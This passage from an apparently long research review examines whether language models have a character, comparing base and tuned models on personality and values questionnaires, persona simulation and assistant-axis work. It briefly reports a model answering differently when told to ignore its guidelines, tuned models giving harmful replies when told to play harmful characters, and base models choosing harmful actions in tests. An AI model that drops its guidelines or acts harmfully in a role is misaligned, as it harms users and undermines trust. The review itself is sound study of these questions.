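The probability of agreeing is also 0.5 for "is quiet". If the researcher samples each answer from a fresh prompt, the two answers are independent. They contradict each other half of the time, because the model agrees with both statements or with neither. Cronbach's alpha over many such runs would be 0.

Now suppose that the researcher keeps the first answer in the prompt. Once the text contains agreement with "is talkative", an outgoing speaker fits it better than a reserved one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

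P(outgoing | agreed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The probability that the next answer fits an outgoing speaker is then (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, and each further answer of the same kind makes it more certain that the speaker is outgoing.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Probability that the speaker is outgoing | Probability that the next answer fits an outgoing speaker |
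|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One that fits an outgoing speaker | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two that fit an outgoing speaker | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Over many runs, about half of the completed questionnaires would describe an outgoing person and half a reserved one. With the reverse-keyed items flipped, any two items would correlate at 0.64, which gives a ten-item scale an alpha of 0.95. The model has learned the same thing in both cases, but its alpha is 0 when the prompt leaves out its earlier answers and 0.95 when the prompt includes them. A description of the speaker at the start of the prompt would have a similar effect if the researcher varied the description between runs.

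The values test by Miotto and colleagues may be an example of a base model answering consistently when the prompt indicates who is speaking, because the model's profile became more distinct when its earlier answers stayed in the prompt. However, the model may have been fine-tuned.

Later answers can also resemble earlier ones simply because language models tend to repeat what is already in the text. Reverse-keyed items distinguish the two explanations, since only a model that repeats itself would agree with both "is talkative" and "is quiet".

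A mixture of speakers cannot explain every failure of base models. People reject some statements about themselves, so a model answering as a mixture of people should reject some too. But in the 2023 tests by Song and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 model chose "very accurate" for 78% to 99.8% of the statements, depending on which of five option orders they used. No plausible population would answer this way, so the format of the test probably affected the answers far more than anything the model had learned about people.

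### Personality items as sentences with a gap

Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, turned 50 Big Five items into sentences such as "I am {blank} the life of the party". They compared the probabilities of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" in the blank, without listing answer options in the prompt. They tested GPT-2, a base model, and BERT, which is also untuned but learns to fill gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. Without added context, every trait score was within 26 percentile points of the human median.

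Caron and Srivastava then placed one completed item, such as "I am never the life of the party", before the others. Each trait had 50 such contexts (ten items with five adverbs each), and they rated how much each context should raise or lower the score, from −2 to 2. The actual changes correlated with these ratings at 0.40 in BERT and 0.54 in GPT-2.

Copying could account for some of this, because the context sentence was also one of the ten items they scored. When they replaced the model's answer to that item with the one it gave without context, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40. A model might also repeat the context sentence's adverb for all ten items. Under the questionnaire's scoring key, doing only this would give a correlation of at most about 0.35 before the correction and 0.06 after it. Both corrected correlations are well above 0.06, so both models probably responded to the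 meaning of the context sentence.

In a more realistic test, Caron and Srivastava had 404 people take the same questionnaire and describe their own personality, in most cases in 75 to 150 words. They then gave each description to the model as context and compared its scores with the person's. The correlation was 0.48 for GPT-2, whether or not they had told people about the Big Five beforehand, and 0.40 to 0.44 for BERT. These figures seem to pool all five traits, so differences between the traits' averages may have raised them, but the correlation was positive for each trait in both models. GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by current standards and had no instruction tuning, but they could still use a description of a person to answer a personality test roughly as that person did.

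### Simulating people who took part in surveys

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave Davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, descriptions of real participants in American election surveys. Each short first-person description listed facts such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for the two main candidates' names.

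The more probable name matched the person's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. The correlations, calculated with a method for yes/no data, were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. But the descriptions included the person's party, which is often enough to predict the vote. The match was 97% for strong partisans, 74% to 82% for weak ones and only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party, where guessing would give about 50%. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find such independents hard to predict.

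In another experiment, Argyle and colleagues wrote eleven of a person's survey answers as an interview and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth, much like a questionnaire with earlier answers in view. They then measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). On average, the value was only 0.026 lower with GPT-3's answers than with the human ones. This shows that a base model can continue a coherent set of answers that someone else started. The experiment didn't test whether the model would stay coherent with its own earlier answers, because the eleven in the prompt always came from the person.

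Argyle and colleagues' interpretation of their results is similar to the two-speaker example. They argue that a model's text comes from a combination of many distributions, and that describing the speaker in the prompt selects among them.

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) let models build on their own answers. They asked base models to continue the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 life stories. In one, a person in their sixties recalls going hungry as a child while their mother spent money on roses. The researchers then asked the model demographic questions about each storyteller, matched the stories to real participants in three Pew Research Center surveys, and asked the model six to eight questions from each survey. With each new question, they included the story, the previous questions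 and the model's answers.

| Survey | Alpha, base Llama 3 70B | Alpha, base Mixtral 8x22B | Alpha, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Political typology | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The base Llama 2 models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested had alphas of at most 0.07 on 60-item scales, which implies an average correlation between items of at most about 0.001. An alpha of 0.70 on seven questions implies an average correlation of 0.25. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but the gap is large.

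The story, the earlier answers, or both could have produced these alphas, and Moon and colleagues did not test either one alone. Some repetition of option letters could also have raised them. A stricter measure compares all the correlations between questions with those in the human data. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.33 to 0.42 on this measure, while the simulated respondents differed from people by 0.53 to 1.50 across all methods. So the simulated respondents were about as consistent as people, but their answers to different questions were correlated in partly different ways.

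A long life story may not be necessary. Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% in matching human answers and 27% in consistency in their abstract, but these figures compare carefully matched stories with randomly assigned ones. They also tried a short biography that listed only demographic facts. The best-matched stories brought the answers closer to people's than the biography did in all three surveys with Llama 3, but in only one with Mixtral.

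Later work has extended the method, still using base models to write the life stories. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the single opening question with a long interview, because the original prompt could not reliably produce longer stories. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the procedure as an open platform. Moon and colleagues prefer base models because, in their experience, tuned models write short, evasive life stories and express opinions that lean towards those of certain groups, such as political liberals.

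### Base and tuned models in the same role

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested that preference on three matched pairs, using 59 Pew questions about economic issues. The base models received an interview in which the interviewer asks how the participant would describe themselves politically, the participant answers "I am a Democrat", and the survey question follows. The tuned models were instead told to simulate a participant with that attribute. Neither kind of model saw the answer options. Another language model tried to assign each of 100 free-text replies per question to one of the four options, and succeeded for 79% to 87% of the base models' replies.

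The second column below shows the average distance between the simulated and human answers, in steps along the answer scale, so lower is better. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would score 0.582. The other columns are about the differences between six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

| Pair | Distance from human answers, base → tuned | Rank correlation with human group differences, base → tuned | Size of group differences relative to people, base → tuned |
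|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 → 0.703 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.69 → 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 → 0.573 | 0.68 → 0.35 | 0.66 → 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 → 0.643 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 2.06 |

The base models reproduced the human answers better than the tuned models in every pair. They understated the differences between groups by about a third, while the tuned models doubled them. But on another measure, which ignores how far apart the options are on the scale, the base models did better than an even spread of answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap between them.

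The experiment sampled each question separately, so it can't show whether one simulated Democrat would answer all 59 questions consistently. It does show that the answer format can hide what a base model has picked up about a speaker. When Grief-Albert and colleagues instead read first-token probabilities from a lettered list, the base Qwen3 14B did little better than an even spread across the options. They suspect this was because the model favored certain positions in the list.

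Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test for values in *Stick to your Role!*. They told 21 base and tuned models to play characters, using either 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas. Each model held a short conversation in character about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar, and then answered the PVQ-40. The researchers checked whether the characters kept the same order on each value from one topic to the next. For example, a character who values tradition more than another after talking about chess should also do so after talking about grammar. A rank-order stability of 1 means the order never changed.

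Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a tuned model, was the most stable, scoring 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real-world personas. The base model Qwen 72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. It was more stable on the Tolkien characters than two tuned versions of GPT-3.5, which scored 0.20 and 0.15. Even the best models' scores are modest, and a stable model may still give answers that don't suit the character.

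Kovač and colleagues also ran the test without assigning a character, measuring how well each model kept its own ranking of the ten values. Without a character, every tuned model was more stable than its base version. With characters, they found the benefit of tuning less conclusive. This difference is consistent with tuning partly making up for the lack of a specified speaker, but the two conditions measured stability differently, so it is only weak evidence.

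### An assistant as the speaker

A prompt can also say that the speaker is an AI assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three requests with example replies. They gave base models this prompt with each of 1,000 test requests, and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. For comparison, they tried a template that only marked where the request ended and the reply should begin.

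| Model | Base, plain template | Base, assistant prompt | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The largest change was in safety, where the base Llama 2 70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. One of the three examples in the prompt shows a considerate reply to someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money, so the prompt demonstrated the behaviour the graders were looking for.

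Lin and colleagues also had the tuned Llama 2 7B write replies and checked, token by token, what its base model would have written next. The tuned model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences involved words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they became rarer as the reply went on. At each point the base model was given the tuned model's reply so far, and as in the two-speaker example, this earlier text made it increasingly clear who was talking.

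A short prompt works less well as a conversation continues. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the same prompt on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, using MT-Bench, which follows each first request with a second. On the first request, only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original study, matched their tuned versions. On the second, the base models did significantly worse than the tuned ones, possibly because the prompt contained no multi-turn examples.

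### Why did the short biographies fail?

However, Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models answered almost at random even when given short biographies. The models may be unable to keep to a character, in which case a biography in any form should fail, or they may only be poor at following instructions, in which case a biography that reads as ordinary text should work better.

That study's design makes the second explanation plausible. The researchers gave the biography as part of an instruction, not as the speaker's own words in an interview. They also presented each item separately, so a base model could not use its earlier answers to narrow down who was speaking. These choices removed most of what helped base models elsewhere.

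Many of the biographies also revealed little about personality, so a model that only predicts text had no basis for answering as one particular kind of person. This can't be the whole explanation, because some biographies did state a trait, and tuned models answered coherently with the same set. Serapio-García and colleagues also had more explicit descriptions, built from trait adjectives, but used them only on models whose earlier answers had been reliable enough, which excluded every base model.

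Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, three of the base models that failed with the biographies, gave assistant-like replies with Lin and colleagues' prompt. They can evidently keep up a manner of speaking throughout a reply when the prompt demonstrates it. This makes weak instruction following the more likely cause of their failure with the biographies, but a polite and helpful style is much easier to imitate from three examples than a full set of personality traits.

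Most of the successes also involve opinions or votes, where a party label is very informative. The direct evidence on personality comes from the two small models Caron and Srivastava tested, whose answers followed people's self-descriptions only moderately. None of these studies gave a matched base and instruction-tuned pair the same personality questionnaire with the biography written once as an instruction and once as an interview. If the interview version raised a base model's alpha on a scale with many reverse-keyed items, the instruction format would be the cause of the lower alpha. If alpha stayed near zero even with explicit descriptions and the earlier answers in view, the model would be unable to sustain the character.

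## Does a character exist only after post-training?

The comparisons of base and tuned models suggest a short argument:

1. Base models have no stable profile.
2. Tuned models have one.
3. Having a character consists in having a stable profile.
4. So a character exists only after post-training.

The first premise holds for some base models and prompts, but not in general. The base Llama 2 models answered almost at random, but three of the four base models that Song and colleagues tested ranked values much as their tuned versions did. Base models also answer more coherently when the prompt identifies the speaker.

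Tuned models are steadier, as the second premise requires, but response bias accounts for most of the differences between them. Meyer and colleagues found a larger average bias on risk questionnaires and tasks (0.51) than on personality scales (0.30), so a model's apparent profile depends partly on the choice of test. A tuned model's account of itself can also change with the question. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small tuned model, OLMo 2 1B, several questions 25 times each. It denied being conscious 23 times, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with walks by a river and birdsong.

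The third premise is the weakest. A model that answers 4 to every item has a perfectly stable profile and no character. Conversely, a base model that portrays a different but consistent person on each run has no stable profile, although every one of those people has a character. It helps to separate three things that "having a character" can mean:

| | What it is | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
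| Character | a coherent set of traits that a model can portray | answers that fit together once the prompt describes the speaker |
| Default speaker | the character that answers when the prompt describes nobody | steady answers to a bare questionnaire |
| Disposition | a tendency that guides what the model does, beyond how it describes itself | choices in tasks, including in text that is not the assistant's own |

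A bare questionnaire can at best detect a default speaker, so the argument supports at most the claim that post-training makes a model's default speaker steadier. Researchers disagree about what underlies that change and give four main answers.

### Post-training makes the character

On one view, a base model is a simulator that can produce the words of many speakers but is not itself any of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit several forerunners, including the pseudonymous writers janus (*Simulators*, 2022) and nostalgebraist (*the void*, 2025), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who describe a model's behaviour as role play. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, quotes Kulveit as saying that the base model "does not care or have values". On this view, the assistant is one of many characters that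 a prompt or further training can make the model play.

A simulator can portray characters before any post-training, so this view supports the argument's conclusion only if "character" means the default speaker. The view predicts that the base model in a matched pair has no preferences of its own. A strict version also predicts that the tuned model shows the assistant's preferences only when the assistant is speaking, and that it otherwise continues text as its base model would.

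Marks and colleagues tested both predictions with a coin flip. A user's message says that the flip will decide whether the user requests a harmless or a harmful task, then breaks off just before the result. The model then predicts the user's next word. In one example, where heads led to the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

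Nguyen repeated the test on matched pairs from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, combining ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones. Each combination came in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin, so that a liking for the word "heads" would cancel out. The measure is:

bias = P(harmless result) − P(harmful result)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(harmless result) = (1 + bias)/2. The base models had a bias near zero at every size, apart from a mild one in the largest Qwen model. Most of the tuned models favoured the harmless result:

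| Tuned model | Bias | P(harmless result) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% |

Nguyen reports that the bias grows with model size within each family, except in one small Gemma model, which slightly favoured the harmful result. The figures for Qwen 14B and 32B do not quite fit that pattern either.

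The base models behaved as the simulator view predicts, but the prompts never asked them to portray an assistant, so the test doesn't show whether they could. The tuned models' behaviour contradicts the strict version of that view. The missing word is part of the user's message, and developers normally train a model only on the assistant's replies. The preference therefore acts as a disposition here, although guessing a coin flip is a very minor behaviour.

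Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice in one narrow area. The fine-tuning targeted only the assistant's replies to ordinary requests, but in Llama 3.1 8B, dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice each reversed the coin-flip bias, to −0.14 and −0.17 respectively. Changing the assistant's character thus changed the model's predictions about the user.

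Only some post-training has this effect. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared during preference training on chat replies. A sister model, trained through the same stages to reason step by step, never developed it, possibly because its preference training was based on the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct.

Nguyen offers two explanations for the bias in the model's predictions of the user's words. The assistant may still be a character that also affects how the model predicts other speakers. Or post-training may have put the preference into the simulator itself, in which case the character and the simulator are no longer separate. The results fit both explanations.

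Other evidence is also mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued with the code of a computer notebook, much as a base model might. However, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that tuned models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing a text themselves. That ability is hard to explain if post-training only makes one character more likely.

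### Post-training selects the character

Marks and colleagues argue for a different account, the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. Each post-training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

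In its purest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to speakers:

odds of a character after training = odds before × (P(reply | character) / P(reply | others)), multiplied over all the replies

Suppose a base model gives a helpful adviser a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the speaker, and each training reply is twice as probable from the adviser as from anyone else (these numbers are made up). After 10 replies, the adviser's chance is about 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. Before training, the adviser would have had almost no effect on the base model's answers to a bare questionnaire, even though the model had already learned the character. On this account, an erratic base profile is weak evidence about which characters the model knows.

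Marks and colleagues consider the pure form somewhat too strong. The coin-flip result and a few internal features that researchers find only in tuned models count against it. They are also unsure how much the assistant's character explains. On what they call the operating system view, the model only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask.

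The selection account predicts that a tuned model's character can largely be found in its base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) states that, under this account, studying the base model should explain much of the tuned model's behaviour, or all of it if the strongest form of the account holds.

The most direct test comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the models' internal activations over the replies in each role. The main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to professional ones, such as reviewer and consultant, at the other. The default assistant sat close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined a direction in the model's activations:

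Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

Two experiments used base models. The first repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using replies written by the tuned version. The main dimensions were nearly identical. Because the base model only read these replies, the result shows that it distinguishes the characters in much the same way, but not that it would portray them unprompted.

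In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested how the axis changes a base model's text. They took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With a stronger push towards the assistant, the speaker in the completions was more often a therapist, a consultant or something similar, and less often described a religious purpose. Friendly and helpful traits became more common, while outgoing and anxious traits became rarer in Gemma, and creative and curious ones became rarer in Llama.

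Those changes partly match the results on TRAIT, where tuning usually raised agreeableness and lowered extraversion. Neuroticism doesn't match, because tuning usually raised it. The partial match suggests that some of the score changes are associated with a type of helpful professional that base models already represent, but it doesn't show that they represent the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects helpful human characters at first and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

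*The Assistant Axis* also weakens the premise that tuned models have a stable profile, describing them as only loosely tethered to the assistant character. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. Instructions to play a harmful character led to harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without such instructions.

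*Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that when tuned models role-play other characters, those characters keep a core of the internal features associated with the assistant, to varying degrees. This may be one reason a character in a tuned model differs from the same character in its base model.

Fine-tuning can also change how a base model plays a character that only a prompt sets up. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned base models on stories about contrasting characters, without any chat format, then prompted them with a few examples to act as a helpful assistant. The assistant picked up habits mainly from the story characters who resembled it. Post-trained models show the same selective learning, but the base models' results show that it doesn't depend on post-training.

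*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports that base models encode the emotions in a text as well as tuned models do, and presents this as evidence for persona selection. But a model needs to recognise emotions to predict what people write, whether or not it later uses that ability to play an assistant.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

A base model may have learned the assistant character from chatbots as well as from helpful people. Recent web text contains chatbot transcripts, and Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters of current ones. If so, the base model in a recent matched pair does not show what a model is like before any exposure to AI assistants.

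Šekrst looked for this effect in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia's training text, the Pile, predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2's includes some. The table shows how often four phrases occur per billion tokens in the Pile, in Dolma (a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining text) and in the data for two stages of OLMo 2's post-training.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Instruction tuning | Preference training |
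|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The base OLMo model learned to write about chatbots but rarely wrote as one, although Šekrst had expected it to pick up the standard chatbot phrases from its pretraining text. Across its pretraining checkpoints, 29% of its continuations referred to an AI in the third person. Roughly 2% (765 continuations) contained a first-person statement by an AI, and 74% of those came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. Pythia produced such statements in 0.15% of its continuations, all of them apparently by accident.

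The share of continuations with a first-person AI statement rose from 1.8% in the final base model to 31.1% after instruction tuning. When Šekrst removed the chat template from the tuned model, the share fell to 7.1%. The base model could already portray a chatbot, but instruction tuning made the chatbot the default speaker, and that default largely depended on the chat format. These results distinguish a character the model can portray from its default speaker more clearly than any questionnaire study does.

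These results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, however, and OLMo differs from Pythia in more than its chatbot text. Counting fixed phrases also misses transcripts that use other wording. A larger model trained on more recent text could have a much stronger tendency to answer as an assistant before any post-training.

An experiment with larger models shows that pretraining text can determine how a base model portrays an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model was told that it was an AI assistant and chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of situations. With ordinary web text, the base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the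 data, lowered it to 9%. The invented documents described situations like those in the test, but the drop was about as large on questions without matching documents (from 40% to 6%).

The difference persisted after all the models had gone through the same post-training. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the one with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. This is strong evidence for the selection account, because the tuned assistant's behavior depended on what the base model had read about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the base model's rate to 51%, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which complicates this interpretation.

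Researchers often can't check how much chatbot text a base model has seen, because access to a model's weights does not guarantee access to its training data (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026). This makes it harder to interpret the similarity that Song and colleagues found between the values profiles of base and tuned models. The Qwen and Gemma base models may have learned their value priorities from text written by people, by chatbots or by both. The base Llama 2 models are older and probably saw much less chatbot text, which could be one reason their answers were more erratic, although the tests also differed.

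### The tests show no personality at either stage

A third group of researchers doubts that the questionnaires measure personality in either kind of model. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on Big Five tests with six features that psychologists commonly require of a personality trait.

| A trait should... | Their assessment for language models |
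|---|---|
| be an internal factor behind the answers | mixed evidence |
| be stable over time | too little evidence |
| be consistent across situations | scores change with the prompt, the assigned role and the conversation partner |
| distinguish individuals | most models share one socially desirable profile |
| influence behaviour | mixed evidence |
| summarise behaviour usefully | no, since items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply to models |

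They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six criteria, so the tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. If they are right, tuning can change a model's scores but will not turn them into measurements of a personality. The later study of 244 models by Zierahn and colleagues is consistent with this, since tuning changed the scores but the answers did not separate into five traits. Nobody has yet checked all six criteria in the same matched pairs of base and tuned models.

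Some criteria matter more than others in deciding whether a model has a character. For three of them, the evidence is mixed or missing, which doesn't show that models fail them. Models that share one profile could all have the same character. Changes caused by an assigned role are weak evidence against a character, because an actor who fills in a questionnaire in role still has a personality. Changes caused by irrelevant wording are stronger evidence against one.

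*LLMs Aren't Human* accepts that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions, and calls for tests designed to find them.

### A character may need a test built for models

Meyer and colleagues also leave open whether the problem is with the models or the tests. If it is with the tests, a questionnaire based on how models actually differ should give reliable scores, perhaps even for base models, and show more clearly what tuning changes.

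Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) built such a questionnaire in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They based it on an earlier finding, reported in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in models' scores on 45 human questionnaires. This dimension reflects how far a model presents itself as having experiences. The new questionnaire splits it into two scales of 24 items each. Scale A covers claims that developers tend to discourage, such as distress, loss of control and a desire for power. Scale B covers claims that suit a friendly assistant, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

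Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from 11 organisations, using scores from 0 to 1. Scale B rose after tuning in 62 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average change was positive for every organisation. Scale A rose by 0.04 on average, but changes in individual pairs ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. They conclude that post-training almost always gives models a warm self-description, while limits on claims of distress depend more on the developer and the size of the model.

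Two features of the design make the rise in scale B less certain. The base models received a plain prompt and could answer only with a number from the scale, while the tuned models answered through their chat templates, so the comparison combines the effects of tuning and format. Each scale also has only 4 reverse-keyed items, so a response bias b raises both scores by:

b × (20 − 4)/24 = 0.67b

An increase of 0.30 in the bias would be enough to raise scale B by 0.20, but it would raise scale A by the same amount, and scale A rose by only 0.04. Response bias could therefore explain the whole rise in scale B only if tuning also lowered scale A by 0.16 for some other reason. That is possible, because Plisiecki and colleagues believe tuning suppresses such claims in many models.

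The new test measures base models better than the human questionnaires do, but not as well as it measures tuned models. Cronbach's alpha for scale A was 0.62 among base models and 0.87 among tuned ones. For scale B, the items related to the underlying dimension about equally well in both groups. The test can therefore partly detect differences between base models. The two scales were harder to tell apart before tuning, which suggests that post-training shapes the structure of the self-descriptions as well as their level.

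Plisiecki and colleagues also had each model answer as a typical person. In one matched pair, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model's score on scale A when answering as itself fell from 0.47 before tuning to 0.08 after. When it answered as a person, its agreement with the same kind of statement stayed at roughly 0.45. In this pair, tuning changed how the default speaker described itself but barely changed how the model portrayed a person. The researchers limit their claims to self-presentation and leave open whether a model that stops reporting distress also behaves differently.
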